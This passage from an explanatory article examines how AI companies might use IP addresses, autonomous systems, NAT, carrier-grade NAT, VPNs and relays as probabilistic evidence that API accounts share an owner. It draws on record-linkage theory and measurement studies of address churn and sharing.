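# IP addresses, autonomous systems and residential proxies as evidence that AI API accounts share an owner

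## What does an AI company see of the network behind a request?

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the company's servers over the internet and receive the model's answer. Every request arrives with an IP address, the number the servers use to send the reply to the right place. A company that suspects one person or firm of hiding behind many customer names can look for overlaps in these addresses and the networks they belong to, as investigators of spam and payment fraud have long done. The company can collect this evidence with little effort, because it comes with every request whether or not the customer wants to supply it, but the evidence is easy to misread.

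AI companies need evidence that accounts share an owner because bans and usage limits apply to individual accounts, and someone with several accounts can get around both. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resale services that replace each banned account with a new one, including a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. According to *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic's manual for a version of its Claude models sold through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rate limits and a monthly spending cap apply to each customer organisation, so someone who controls ten organisations has ten allowances.

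Keys, accounts, organisations and actors are distinct. An API key is a secret string that the customer's software sends with each request to prove its right to use the service. An account is a customer's registration with the company, usually with an email address and a payment method. An organisation is the unit under which AI companies group an API customer's members, keys and billing. The actor is the person or group that controls one or more accounts. Investigators have to infer who the actor is because no database lists it.

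OpenAI's *Audit Logs*, the reference page for a record that customers can retrieve of changes in their own organisation, shows how the lower levels fit together. An organisation contains projects. People join it by invitation, as owners or members. Each key belongs either to a user or to a service account, which is an identity for a program and not for a person. One organisation can thus hold hundreds of keys, and the company needs no detective work to connect them, since its own records already do. The difficulty begins between organisations. (Both OpenAI and Anthropic have a field named "actor" in their customer logs, but it denotes only the user, key or process behind a single action. Here the word always means whoever is in control.)

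### From the customer's machine to the log

When a developer runs a program at home that calls a model, her laptop connects from a private address, such as 192.168.1.20, which is valid only on her home network. The connection also uses a port, a number up to 65,535 that lets one machine keep many connections apart. Her router then performs network address translation (NAT). It replaces the private address with the household's single public address, assigns a port of its own, and records the pairing so that replies reach the laptop. Her flatmate's phone and the television use the same public address. Engineers call this the egress address, and it is the only one of the household's addresses that the AI company receives. Some internet providers repeat the translation on a larger scale and put many households behind one address, which is known as carrier-grade NAT.

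Traffic between the flat and the AI company crosses several autonomous systems. An autonomous system (AS) is a network, or group of networks, under one routing policy, such as that of a broadband provider, university or cloud company. Each AS has a number, the ASN, and announces to neighbouring systems which prefixes it can deliver to. A prefix is a block of consecutive addresses that share their leading bits; 203.0.113.0/24, for example, covers the 256 addresses that share the same first 24 bits. These announcements are public, so the AI company can look up which AS announces any egress address and make a fair guess whether the address belongs to a home connection or a data centre. The lookup identifies the network operator but not the subscriber, because only the provider knows which household had the address at a given minute.

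At the AI company, a front-end server accepts the connection, decrypts the request and typically opens a second connection to the machines that check the key and run the model. Those machines would otherwise log only the front end's address, so the front end copies the address that connected to it into a header, a line of text sent with the request. A client can also write anything it likes in such a header, so only the copy made by a front end the company controls counts as evidence. The resulting log line can hold the time, the address, the key and its organisation, and the user agent, which is the client software's description of itself.

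Relays change the address on that line. A virtual private network (VPN) carries the developer's traffic through a tunnel to a server elsewhere, and the AI company logs that server's address. A proxy does much the same for a single program by accepting her request and making its own to the destination. Residential proxies send the traffic through someone else's home or mobile connection, so looking up the address returns an ordinary broadband provider. The device whose address the destination receives is called the exit node.

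Despite these limits, the source address of an API request is hard to fake. Anyone can write a false source address on a single packet, but API traffic normally runs over TCP, which opens each connection with an exchange of three messages. The client asks to connect, the server replies to the source address with a number meant to be unpredictable (one of about 4.3 billion, or 2³²), and the client must acknowledge that number. A forger would have to guess it, because the reply goes to the real holder of the address. Even a correct guess would not be enough, because the encryption that follows requires the client to respond to fresh random values from the server, which the forger cannot read either. Somebody who controls a router on the path, or who diverts the routing of a whole prefix, can receive replies meant for others. But this takes far more control over the network than an ordinary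 customer has, and diverted routes tend to show up in public routing data.

A completed connection proves only that a device able to receive traffic at that address took part at that moment. The address identifies the last hop, which may be the actor's own laptop, a family's router, a VPN server with thousands of customers, or an application that serves a small city.

### When a company can record an address, and how long it keeps it

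A customer connects to an AI company on several kinds of occasion, and each gives the company, or a partner, a chance to log an address:

- Sign-up, when a browser connects before there is any account. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, the manual for a log that business customers can retrieve, lists an IP address and user agent even for events that precede a completed sign-in.
- Login to the console, the website where customers manage their keys and bills. OpenAI logs successful and failed logins and has a field for the address of the session.
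- Payment. Card forms often belong to an outside payment processor, which then receives the buyer's address directly.
- Creation of a key, which both OpenAI and Anthropic log as an event of its own.
- Each call to a model, when what connects is usually the customer's software and not a person's browser.

These addresses can all differ for an honest customer. In a five-person firm, the founder might sign up from her kitchen, an accountant might enter the card details at an office across town, and a developer might create the key over the company VPN. The product runs on rented cloud machines, so its calls come from a hosting network (one that mainly serves data-centre machines), and their address may change whenever the cloud provider replaces a machine. If the developer keeps a second account for tests and uses it only from his flat, the firm's two accounts may never share an address. An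 investigator who relied on addresses would attribute the accounts to two actors, an error called a false split.

The opposite error, a false merge, is as easy to make. Suppose a freelancer sets up accounts for three clients from her own desk. The accounts share an IP address at sign-up and key creation but not afterward, because each client's own servers make the API calls. A match at sign-up should therefore be weighed differently from a match across months of calls, which is evidence about who runs the machines rather than who set up the accounts.

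Some logged addresses do not belong to the customer. Anthropic warns that certain entries about a model's stored memories currently show 0.0.0.0, regardless of who performed the action. An analyst who matched accounts on that value would link unrelated customers. Anthropic also warns that processes it runs on a user's behalf can appear under that user's name. Its apps load chats in the background, and each load creates an entry that looks like a view.

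The companies' policies make it fairly clear how much they collect. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the IP address among the log data that the company gathers automatically, along with browser type, time zone and device identifiers. According to the policy, OpenAI derives a rough location from the address, partly to detect unusual logins. An undated version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* has a similar list that also includes the customer's mobile operator or internet provider. Anthropic's Claude audit logs have columns for the IP address, device ID and user agent, which are filled in where the information is available. A customer may also show where it expects its traffic to come from by setting up an allowlist, a list of the addresses or ranges that it permits. OpenAI logs when an organisation creates or changes one.

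The policies are much vaguer about retention, and neither sets a number of days for address logs. Anthropic keeps personal data "as long as reasonably necessary" for its purposes. OpenAI's wording is similar, but OpenAI may keep data longer from an account it has banned for breaking its rules, to protect its services from fraud and abuse. A company needs that data to compare a banned customer's next account with the old one.

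The known retention periods for other records at OpenAI and Anthropic do not show what either company stores internally about the address behind each API call, or for how long. OpenAI may keep API content (inputs and outputs) for up to 30 days, according to a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's "zero data retention" option keeps customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs but does not affect its log of administrative events, according to the company's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*. Customers can see that log, and Anthropic offers its own customers an activity feed. The feed goes back six years, though only as far as the day the customer switched it on, and omits model calls, according to Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*.

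### What legitimate intermediaries hide

Most people who use an AI model through the API never connect to the AI company directly. They use an application, such as a tutoring site or a bank's help desk, whose servers receive their messages and make the API calls. The AI company therefore sees a few addresses in a hosting network, all used by one organisation, instead of the addresses of a hundred thousand users. Anthropic's privacy policy also excludes personal data that the company processes on behalf of commercial customers, and refers people to the customer's policy instead.

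Model-routing services also sit between developers and AI companies. A developer holds one key with the router, which forwards requests to several AI companies, often through its own accounts. The router's customers then look to each AI company like one very busy client. An API reseller that breaks the rules also forwards its customers' requests through accounts it controls, so an AI company cannot distinguish it from a router by IP address alone.

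An AI company sees even less when customers use its models through a cloud marketplace. On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running other companies' models, AWS operates the whole system. It copies each developer's software into deployment accounts that only AWS staff control, so the developers have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and completions, according to AWS's *Data protection*. A caller's IP address would be in those logs. Bedrock customers also do not need an Anthropic organisation, so an actor who uses Claude only through Bedrock has no Anthropic account to link.

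Newer models come with stricter monitoring, but on Bedrock AWS does the monitoring itself. AWS's *Data retention* requires customers of the Claude Fable models to let AWS keep their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and possibly review them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* applies the same 30-day limit to traffic that automatic classifiers flag on most OpenAI models. AWS does not pass the material to the developer in either case. For a brief period after Fable 5 arrived in June 2026, using it on Bedrock involved sharing data with Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reported the complaint of Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, that this turned Bedrock into "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". AWS now calls the sharing mode a legacy setting and says it does not share content with model developers.

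On its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, apparently the successor to Vertex AI, Google Cloud keeps prompts and responses for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 30 days, and customers must agree to share them with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. The terms cover prompts and responses but do not mention IP addresses, so Anthropic may have the text of a conversation without knowing which network it came from. If a direct customer has zero data retention, Anthropic receives the IP address with every call but may keep little or none of the text.

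The Claude Platform on AWS lies in between. Anthropic runs the models, while an AWS gateway checks the caller's credentials and forwards a signed token. Anthropic does not state in its manual whether the gateway also forwards the caller's IP address. According to the manual, each sign-up creates a new Anthropic organisation, and a customer cannot convert an existing one but can run both during a move. A company that switches its billing to AWS will therefore appear twice in Anthropic's records for ordinary business reasons, perhaps with a different IP address each time.

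An actor who splits traffic between a direct account, Bedrock and Google Cloud leaves only part of the trail with each company. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI companies. An AI company depends on such exchanges to follow an actor across these services, because its own logs trace requests sent through an intermediary only as far back as the intermediary's servers.

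## How strongly does a shared IP address suggest a shared owner?

Two accounts that share an egress IP address may belong to one actor, or to two unconnected people who use the same office router or VPN server. The strength of the evidence depends on how often accounts with the same owner share an address, compared with how often accounts with different owners do. Statisticians worked on this kind of problem decades before AI APIs existed, when they had to decide whether records in two files, such as a hospital's and a tax office's, described the same person.

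Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, set out a method that is still in wide use. They compared records in pairs and allowed three decisions: the records match, they do not match, or the evidence is too weak to tell at the error rates the user has chosen. For API accounts, the comparison rests on two probabilities:

- *m* is the probability that two accounts share an address if they have the same owner.
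- *u* is the probability that two accounts share an address if they have different owners.

The likelihood ratio for a match is *m*/*u*. If half of all same-owner pairs share an address but only one unrelated pair in a thousand does, a match is 500 times more probable under common ownership. For two accounts that do not share an address, the ratio is (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). Bayes' theorem then combines either ratio with what the investigator believed beforehand:

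odds after the comparison = odds before the comparison × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 80%. LIMSWiki's *Record linkage* notes that Fellegi and Sunter stated their theory in terms of error rates, not prior odds. Their rule sets two thresholds for the ratio. Pairs above the upper threshold count as links, pairs below the lower one count as non-links, and a clerk reviews the rest. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016), they proved that this rule leaves the clerk as little to review as possible for fixed error rates. An AI company can likewise treat two accounts as one customer, keep them separate, or pass them to an analyst.

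A company can estimate *u* from random pairs of accounts in its own logs, because almost all such pairs have different owners. Estimating *m* is harder because the company needs pairs it already knows share an owner, and those come either from customers who declare their accounts or from actors it has caught. Undetected actors may behave differently from both groups.

### Rare addresses and crowded ones

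In 1959 Howard Newcombe, whose work Fellegi and Sunter later formalised, gave more weight to agreement on uncommon values. Two records with the surname Smith may well describe different people, but a surname shared by only a dozen families leaves far fewer candidates. IP addresses vary in the same way, since some serve one household and others a whole campus. A single average *u* (the probability that two accounts with different owners share an address) would therefore understate the evidence from a match on a household's address and overstate the evidence from a match on a campus address.

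Given the first account's address, *u* is the chance that a random unrelated account also used it. The investigator calculates *u* by dividing the number of unrelated accounts expected at that address by the number of other accounts in the logs. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019) has a formula of the same form.

In this invented example, an AI company has one million accounts, and the owner of the first account has, on average, one other account. The prior odds that any particular second account has the same owner are therefore about one in a million. Half of all same-owner pairs share an address, so *m* is 0.5.

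| Unrelated accounts expected at the address | *u* | *m*/*u* | Odds after a match | Probability of one owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 million | 50 million | 50 to 1 | about 98% |
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 500,000 | 1 to 2 | about 33% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 to 200 | about 0.5% |

Even in the last row, the match makes common ownership 5,000 times more likely, but the probability is still only 0.5% because the investigator started with a million candidates. The size of the customer base cancels out, and with these assumptions the odds after a match are *m* divided by the number of unrelated accounts expected at the address. The investigator mainly has to find out whether that number is closer to 0.01 or to 100.

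A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. About 500,000 of those pairs belong to the same owner, and 250,000 of these also share an address. The number of unrelated pairs sharing an address would be about 5,000 if every address were as rare as the one in the first row, and 50 million if every address were as common as the one in the last row.

How strongly a shared address suggests a shared owner depends on the number of other customers at the address, which can be much smaller than the number of people. If one adult in 200 has an account with the company, the expected number of other customers in a flat with two other adults is 0.01. A software firm with twenty staff may have many more customers at its address than an office of two hundred people who never use the API. The next section gives measured numbers of users behind shared addresses.

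Counting the accounts at an address can mislead an investigator about how many people share it, because one person may own many of the accounts. If one person opened 300 accounts from a home connection, it would look as busy as a campus network, and an investigator who assumed the accounts had 300 different owners would wrongly dismiss the shared address as evidence. The investigator needs an independent estimate of how many people use the address, for instance from the type of network or from the address's history before the accounts appeared.

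Crowded addresses also produce most of the raw matches. One hundred unrelated accounts behind one address form 4,950 pairs, while two flatmates' accounts form one. A company that lists every pair of accounts sharing an address and works down the list will spend most of its time on universities and VPN servers.

The probability of a shared owner also depends on the prior. If the first account belonged to a network as large as the one Anthropic described, which had more than 20,000 accounts, the prior odds in the invented example would be about 1 to 49. A match at the crowded address would then raise the probability to about 99%. But this assumes that *m* is still 0.5, meaning that half of the network's accounts used that one address. An operation spread over thousands of addresses would have a much smaller *m*. The investigator usually does not know at the outset which kind of owner she is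 dealing with.

Even at the 98% in the first row, one match in 51 would join accounts of different people, which would add up to thousands of false merges if the company banned both accounts every time. The calculation also assumes that other customers are distributed at random, but people who share an address often share a trade. Flatmates who study computer science together are more likely than two random adults to both have API accounts, which raises *u* at the kind of address where a match looks most convincing.

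### Different addresses are weak evidence of different owners

In the example, the ratio for a non-match is 0.5 divided by a number very close to 1, so a non-match halves the odds, from one in a million to one in two million. A match at the rare address multiplies them by 50 million. The match has a much larger effect because strangers very rarely match, while non-matches are common both between strangers and between accounts with the same owner.

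Finding no shared IP address does little to weaken a strong suspicion that two accounts have the same owner. Suppose a shared payment card has already made an investigator 90% sure, which is odds of 9 to 1. If she then finds that the accounts never shared an address, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, and she should still be about 82% sure.

A non-match would be stronger evidence if *m* were close to 1. With an *m* of 0.99, it would cut the odds a hundredfold. A value that high may be realistic for two keys that run on the same rented server, but hardly for the scattered staff of the five-person firm in the previous section.

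One machine can also use many addresses. Böck, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, warn that counting addresses can drastically overestimate the number of bots (infected computers that criminals control remotely), because internet providers commonly give their customers new addresses. TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at NDSS 2023* gives the simplified example of a provider that reassigns addresses every 24 hours, in which case seven addresses seen over seven days are probably one bot. With such a provider, two accounts used from the same laptop on alternate days would never share an address.

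### How long a subscriber keeps an IPv4 address

The value of *m* therefore depends partly on how long a connection keeps the same address. The measurements here cover IPv4, the older address format, which has only about 4.3 billion addresses. The newer IPv6 needs separate treatment. Most home connections have dynamic addresses. The provider lends the router an address from a pool for a limited time, called a lease, which the router can usually renew before it runs out. A router that stays on may keep its address for months. It may get a new one after a long power cut, when the provider reorganises its pools, or if the provider ends every session after a fixed time.

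IP addresses looked like fairly good identifiers in 2006. In *Peering Through the Shroud*, Casado and Freedman (2007) studied 177 million web requests made by almost 7 million machines between March and September of that year. For one month they also used cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser, to follow about 538,000 clients from one address to the next. Of these, 72% used a single address for periods of up to two weeks. Casado and Freedman also estimated how often blocking a misbehaving client's address would affect other clients. Over 90% of blocks would have affected no other client, and 1.4% would have affected more than ten. When the address belonged to a proxy, however, 53% of blocks would have affected at least one other client.

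These results surprised Casado and Freedman, who had expected blocking to harm far more bystanders. The results do not carry over directly to a present-day API. The study predates the mass use of smartphones and most of the address sharing that providers have since adopted because IPv4 addresses are scarce. The 90% is an average over addresses, so a campus address counts as much as a flat's, although far more clients share it. "No other client" means no other visitor to the sites that took part. A busier server would have recorded more clients at the same addresses, just as an AI company's *u* grows with its customer base.

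*Don't Count Me Out* (Mishra, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2020) followed individual browsers more closely. Volunteers installed an extension that sent their IP address to a server every four hours between June and September 2019. After excluding everyone who took part for less than 60 days, the researchers had 2,230 users (strictly, browsers) with 34,488 addresses over 111 days.

About 77% of the addresses lasted less than a week, and the average was 9.3 days. Yet 87% of users had at least one address that lasted over a month, and 70% had one that lasted more than two months. This is possible because a laptop gets a new address in every café but keeps returning to the same one at home. The home address is the useful one for comparing accounts, and most people in the sample had a similarly long-lasting address.

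Mishra and colleagues measured how long a user kept an address by counting from the first sighting to the last, even if the user had other addresses in between. A volunteer who used an address in June and again in August counts as having kept it all summer, although a neighbour might have held it in July. The volunteers all used desktop or laptop browsers and had chosen to install a tool about online tracking, so they were not typical internet users, though they may not have been very different from people who write software that uses an API.

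*DynamIPs* (Padmanabhan, Rula and colleagues, 2020) used a better source of data on home connections, RIPE Atlas, which is a network of small measuring devices, called probes, that volunteers plug in at home. Every hour, each probe contacts a server that records the probe's public IP address. Between September 2014 and May 2020, 9,448 of the 15,982 probes recorded at least one change of address.

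Padmanabhan and colleagues also weighted each address duration by its length, because a simple count overrepresents customers whose addresses change often. If one customer gets a new address every day and another every month, a year's log contains 365 one-day durations and 12 one-month durations. In a simple count, 97% of the durations are one day, even though half of the customers keep each address for a month. For a duration *d* that occurs *n* times, they divided *n* × *d* by the sum of all durations, which gives the probability that a customer is in a period of that length at a random moment.

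Providers differed greatly in how often they changed customers' addresses. Deutsche Telekom's 589 probes recorded about 219,000 changes of IPv4 address, or about 370 each. The 415 probes at Comcast, an American provider, recorded about 4,400, or about 11 each. On lines without IPv6, many addresses lasted exactly one day at Deutsche Telekom, a day and a half at Proximus in Belgium, a week at Orange in France and two weeks at BT in Britain. Regular schedules for renumbering customers without IPv6 were found in 35 networks. Earlier work by Padmanabhan found that providers with a schedule most often change addresses every 24 hours or a multiple of that.

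Addresses generally lasted longer on lines that had both IPv4 and IPv6, often for months. They also lasted longer late in the study than early on, including at Deutsche Telekom and Orange. The true durations are probably longer, since the researchers could measure only those that began and ended with an observed change. Of the probes that never recorded a change, 45% had been running for more than a year.

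For phones, the best evidence in *DynamIPs* comes from the logs of a content delivery network, a company that serves web pages for many sites. The paper measured how long a block of 256 IPv4 addresses stayed paired with the same IPv6 prefix. The median was 61 days on fixed lines, but 75% of pairings on mobile networks lasted a day or less. These figures don't measure how long a single IPv4 address lasts, and the researchers could not tell whether the IPv4 block or the IPv6 prefix changed first on mobile networks. Still, an investigator should not expect two accounts used from one phone on different days to share an address.

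More recent work confirms that providers still move customers between addresses, though it tracks blocks of addresses rather than individual subscribers. *Ebb and Flow* (Baltra, Song and Heidemann, 2024) presents a method for detecting when a provider's maintenance moves users to other addresses. It also reports that address use follows a daily pattern in about 2.8% of autonomous systems, and that in some of these it changes by more than 20% each day. That figure includes people switching their equipment on and off, so it cannot replace the durations from the probes.

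### Choosing the time window

An investigator has to decide how close in time two visits to an address must be to count as a match. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider changes addresses daily and that each household has an expected 0.01 unrelated accounts. If both accounts used the address within the same hour, the first row of the table applies, and the probability of one owner is about 98%. If the investigator accepts any two visits in the same month, about 30 households will have held the address, with an expected 0.3 unrelated accounts among them. With *m* still at 0.5, the probability drops to about 63%.

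Two visits from the same address three weeks apart are even weaker evidence with that provider. The household that had the address on the first date has almost certainly lost it by the second, so the match is almost no evidence of a shared owner. With a provider whose customers keep their addresses for months, the same gap would hardly weaken the evidence. An AI company that uses one time window for every network will therefore trust old matches too much in Germany or ignore good ones in the United States.

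Comparing /24 prefixes, which are blocks of 256 addresses that share their first three numbers, partly offsets frequent address changes but also matches unrelated neighbours. When Mishra and colleagues compared prefixes instead of full addresses, the average retention period rose from 9.3 to 19.5 days. But Padmanabhan and colleagues found that 94% of address changes at Deutsche Telekom and 99% at Orange moved the subscriber to a different /24, compared with 49% at Comcast. If each address has 0.01 unrelated accounts, the block has 2.56. Even if *m* rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability that a match reflects a shared owner would be about 21%, compared with 98% for a single address.

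### Repeated matches at the same place

Record linkage often works by adding up evidence from several comparisons. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) gives the logarithm of *m*/*u* as the "matching weight", and adding these logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios. This is correct only if the comparisons are independent once one knows whether the records belong together. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) explains that Fellegi and Sunter made that assumption when they specified the probabilities. The assumption fails for visits from an office, so an investigator who finds two accounts at an office address day after day cannot simply add up the evidence from each day.

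Suppose the crowded address in the table is an office with 100 unrelated customers. A match on Monday has a ratio of 5,000 and leaves the probability of a shared owner at 0.5%. A match on Tuesday adds little, because two colleagues who were both at work on Monday will probably both be there on Tuesday. If the chance of a Tuesday match after a Monday match is 0.90 for two colleagues and 0.95 for two accounts of one person, Tuesday's ratio is only about 1.06, and the probability remains close to 0.5%. An investigator who multiplied by another 5,000 for each new day would wrongly reach 96% on Tuesday and near certainty by Wednesday.

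Repeated non-matches depend on one another just as much as repeated matches do. If a developer always uses one account from his flat and the other from a rented server, a month of logs provides little more information about ownership than the first few days.

A match on a second, separate network adds much more. Suppose the two accounts from the office also share a home line. Some colleagues live together, so assume the chance of this match is 1 in 1,000 for accounts with different owners and 0.5 for accounts with the same owner. The second match then has a likelihood ratio of 500, which raises the probability of a shared owner from 0.5% to about 71%. The main rival explanation is now a couple who work at the same firm, and seeing the accounts at either address on more days would not rule that out.

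Mishra and colleagues tested how distinctive such combinations are. In their sample, 1,046 of the 2,230 users, nearly half, shared one address with somebody else. The most common provider among the original volunteers was M247, a hosting company, which suggests that many of them used VPNs and may explain some of the sharing. The researchers then compared the addresses that each user had kept for more than 30 days. Of almost 2.5 million pairs of users, 99.97% had no such address in common. About 93% of users had a set of these addresses that nobody else had. That figure presumably counts only users with at least one long-lived address, since 13% had none.

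In 44 pairs, the two sets of addresses were identical. The researchers examined the browser fingerprints, the combinations of settings and features that let a website recognise a browser, and concluded that each pair was one person who had installed the extension twice. An AI company faces a similar problem when one person secretly owns two accounts, and in this test identical addresses correctly indicated a shared owner every time. But the test was easy, because the volunteers came from a pool spanning 131 countries and two of them would seldom have lived or worked together, whereas a company with a million customers has many couples and colleagues among them.

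The method also depends on people carrying a laptop between networks. Console logins can show this movement, but a program on a rented server may make all its API calls from one address, leaving no second network to compare.

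## When do many unrelated people share one IPv4 address?

If two accounts share only one address, an investigator has to know how many other customers use it. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) studied traffic from July 2025 at Akamai, a large content delivery network, and found that 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses produced 41.1% of IPv4 requests. It estimated that at least 50 to 100 subscribers generally share each of these addresses.

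### Offices and campuses

An office or university gateway works like a household router, but for hundreds or thousands of people. Colleagues, students and guests on the Wi-Fi all reach the AI company from one public address or a handful of them. Suppose a lecturer asks eighty students to open API accounts before the first class. The accounts appear at one address within a few days, make small test calls, and may all run the lecturer's example code. Someone opening accounts in bulk would produce much the same pattern, so an analyst could easily mistake the eighty students for one actor.

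Neighbours can also share an IPv4 address. Cloudflare, which runs a content delivery network and security services for websites, gives the example of an apartment building whose internet provider sends all the residents' requests through a device with a single address. A sudden series of visits from the building could look much like bot traffic.

Some firms send all their staff's traffic through an outside security service, so it reaches the internet from that service's addresses. Hsu and colleagues examined one such service, which they did not name. In 79% of the countries where it was in heavy use, over 99% of its traffic came from massively shared addresses. If the service puts several client firms behind one address, a match on that address could wrongly link the accounts of two competitors.

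### Cloud gateways and hosting platforms

Companies that rent cloud machines often give them only private addresses and send their outgoing traffic through a NAT gateway with a public address. Normally a single cloud customer rents the gateway, so the machines behind it have one operator, but the API accounts they use may have different owners. For example, a web agency might run chatbots for twelve shops behind one gateway, with each shop paying for its own API account. If one shop broke the AI company's rules and the company wrongly treated all twelve accounts as having one owner, the other eleven shops could lose their service.

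Serverless platforms mix customers more thoroughly. They run each customer's code on demand, sometimes for less than a second, on a shared pool of machines. Unless a customer arranges for a fixed address, its requests usually leave from one of the platform's addresses, and the next request from that address may come from another customer's code. Hosted coding platforms, where people write and run programs in a browser, can have the same effect. Two beginners who followed the same tutorial on the same platform could share an address, a user agent and most of their code.

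In the study of Akamai's traffic, cloud providers accounted for 12% to 14% of massively shared IPv4 traffic (the paper gives both figures), and proxy services produced much of that. Hsu and colleagues looked for addresses whose traffic rises and falls with people's waking hours. A serverless platform that runs many scheduled jobs might not show this pattern, so their figures probably understate how often cloud customers share addresses.

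### VPNs and privacy relays

A commercial VPN can put thousands of subscribers from many countries behind one exit address. Two developers who have never met, and who use the VPN to keep their browsing private from their internet providers, may sign up for an AI API from that address on the same evening. To avoid attributing their accounts to one owner, the AI company has to recognise the address as a VPN exit.

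Apple's iCloud Private Relay sends traffic through two relays so that neither has both the user's identity and her destination. The first receives her IP address, and the second connects to the destination from an address that can reflect her rough location, according to *Recent Trends on Privacy-Preserving Technologies under Standardization at the IETF* (2023). The service covers web browsing, lookups of site names and unencrypted web traffic. A developer who signs in to the console with Apple's browser may therefore share a relay address with unrelated Apple customers from her region, while her program's encrypted API calls come from her home address. A company that compared only sign-up and login addresses could mistakenly attribute her account and theirs to one owner.

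Hsu and colleagues also studied a paid service for phones and computers that works with only a few applications. They do not name it, but the description would fit Private Relay. In 75% of the countries where people used it heavily, over 70% of its traffic came from massively shared addresses. That is lower than for the business service, so an investigator should not assume that every relay address is crowded.

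Apple hides users' IP addresses from the servers of Private Cloud Compute, its cloud system for AI. When an iPhone sends a request, a relay run by another company sees the phone's address but cannot decrypt the request. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) explains that Apple's servers, which can decrypt the request, do not receive the address. An AI company that adopted this design would have no user addresses to compare unless the relay operator handed them over.

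### How carrier-grade NAT works

Subscribers behind a carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT) usually don't know that they share an address, because their internet provider sets up the CGNAT inside its own network, while VPN users generally do know. *One IP address, many users*, a 2025 Cloudflare study by Giotsas and Fayed, calls this the crucial difference between CGNATs and VPNs.

Providers use CGNAT mainly because IPv4 addresses are scarce. The global pool of free addresses ran out in February 2011, according to Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues (2011), in *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers*. A provider with two million subscribers and 50,000 public addresses has to put 40 subscribers behind each address on average. Traffic from a subscriber's home then goes through two translations:

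1. The home router translates the laptop's address as usual, but the router's own address, 100.64.7.9, is not public either. The request leaves the home from port 40211.
2. The provider's CGNAT replaces the router's address and port with the public address 203.0.113.5 and port 23107, and records the change in a table.
3. The AI company replies to 203.0.113.5, port 23107. The CGNAT looks up the port in its table and passes the reply back to the router.

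The router's address in step 1 comes from 100.64.0.0/10, a block of about 4.2 million addresses that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, set aside for this purpose. *IANA-Reserved IPv4 Prefix for Shared Address Space* (Weil, Kuarsingh and colleagues, 2012) explains that providers could not safely use ordinary private addresses, because a customer might already use the same ones at home and some routers fail when the addresses on both sides overlap. There were also too few public addresses left to give each provider its own block, so all providers reuse the same one and must not let packets with these addresses cross into other providers' networks. The AI company never sees the 100.64 address, so it cannot use that address to tell one household from another.

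A public address has 65,536 port numbers, and some providers reserve a fixed block of them for each subscriber. An address can then serve 64 subscribers with blocks of 1,024 ports, or 128 with blocks of 512. *A Multi-perspective Analysis of Carrier-Grade NAT Deployment* (Richter, Wohlfart and colleagues, 2016) found providers using both sizes. A provider that assigns ports only as needed can fit more subscribers on each address, since few subscribers use hundreds of ports at once.

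*Common Requirements for Carrier-Grade NATs (CGNs)* (Perreault, Yamagata and colleagues, 2013) sets out the IETF's requirements for CGNAT equipment. The equipment must be able to limit the number of ports per subscriber, so that one household cannot use up its neighbours' share. By default it must also keep each subscriber on the same public address for all connections, which is called paired pooling. An investigator should therefore still see the same public address for two accounts used on the same home line at the same time.

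Richter and colleagues found, however, that 21% of CGNATs often moved a device between public addresses during a single test. Two accounts on the same laptop behind one of these CGNATs could use different addresses within the same minute, and an investigator who relied on addresses would wrongly attribute them to different owners.

### Why the port number and exact time matter

An address and a date could match any of dozens or thousands of subscribers behind a CGNAT. Durand and colleagues therefore recommend that servers also log the source port and a time accurate to the second. The time must be precise because the CGNAT may soon give the same port to another subscriber. Perreault and colleagues recommend waiting 120 seconds before reusing a port, but they allow immediate reuse in several cases.

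The provider can match these details against its records. To identify a subscriber, it needs a log that records, for each translation, the subscriber, the public address and port, the transport protocol and the time. Perreault and colleagues advise providers not to log destinations, for privacy reasons. A provider that follows this advice cannot search its records for everyone who contacted an AI company at 14:03. Someone has to give it the port and the exact time so that it can find the one subscriber who was using that port.

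Providers generally disclose a subscriber's identity only to the police or under a court order, so a routine investigation of duplicate accounts can't identify the subscriber behind a public address. Even a successful lookup identifies only the person who pays for the connection, who may not have used the API.

Many servers do not record the port. *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, a draft written for the IETF, warns that this makes it increasingly hard for police to identify suspects. An AI company's front end would have to record the port along with the address. Durand and colleagues extend their recommendation to such devices.

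Port numbers could occasionally help the AI company without the provider's cooperation. If a provider gives each household a fixed block of 512 ports, two accounts at one address whose ports always fall in the same block probably belong to the same household. But Richter and colleagues identified fixed blocks in only 17 networks, less than 5% of those where they found CGNAT. An analyst would also need many connections from each account to work out where the blocks begin and end.

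### How common is crowding?

Richter and colleagues used two main methods to find CGNAT. For a week in March 2016, they queried 21.5 million users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose software sometimes reveals the private addresses of other users nearby. If the same private addresses appeared behind several public addresses in one network, the network probably had a CGNAT. They also used Netalyzr, a diagnostic tool that volunteers ran on their devices, to compare each device's or router's address with the public address a server received its traffic from.

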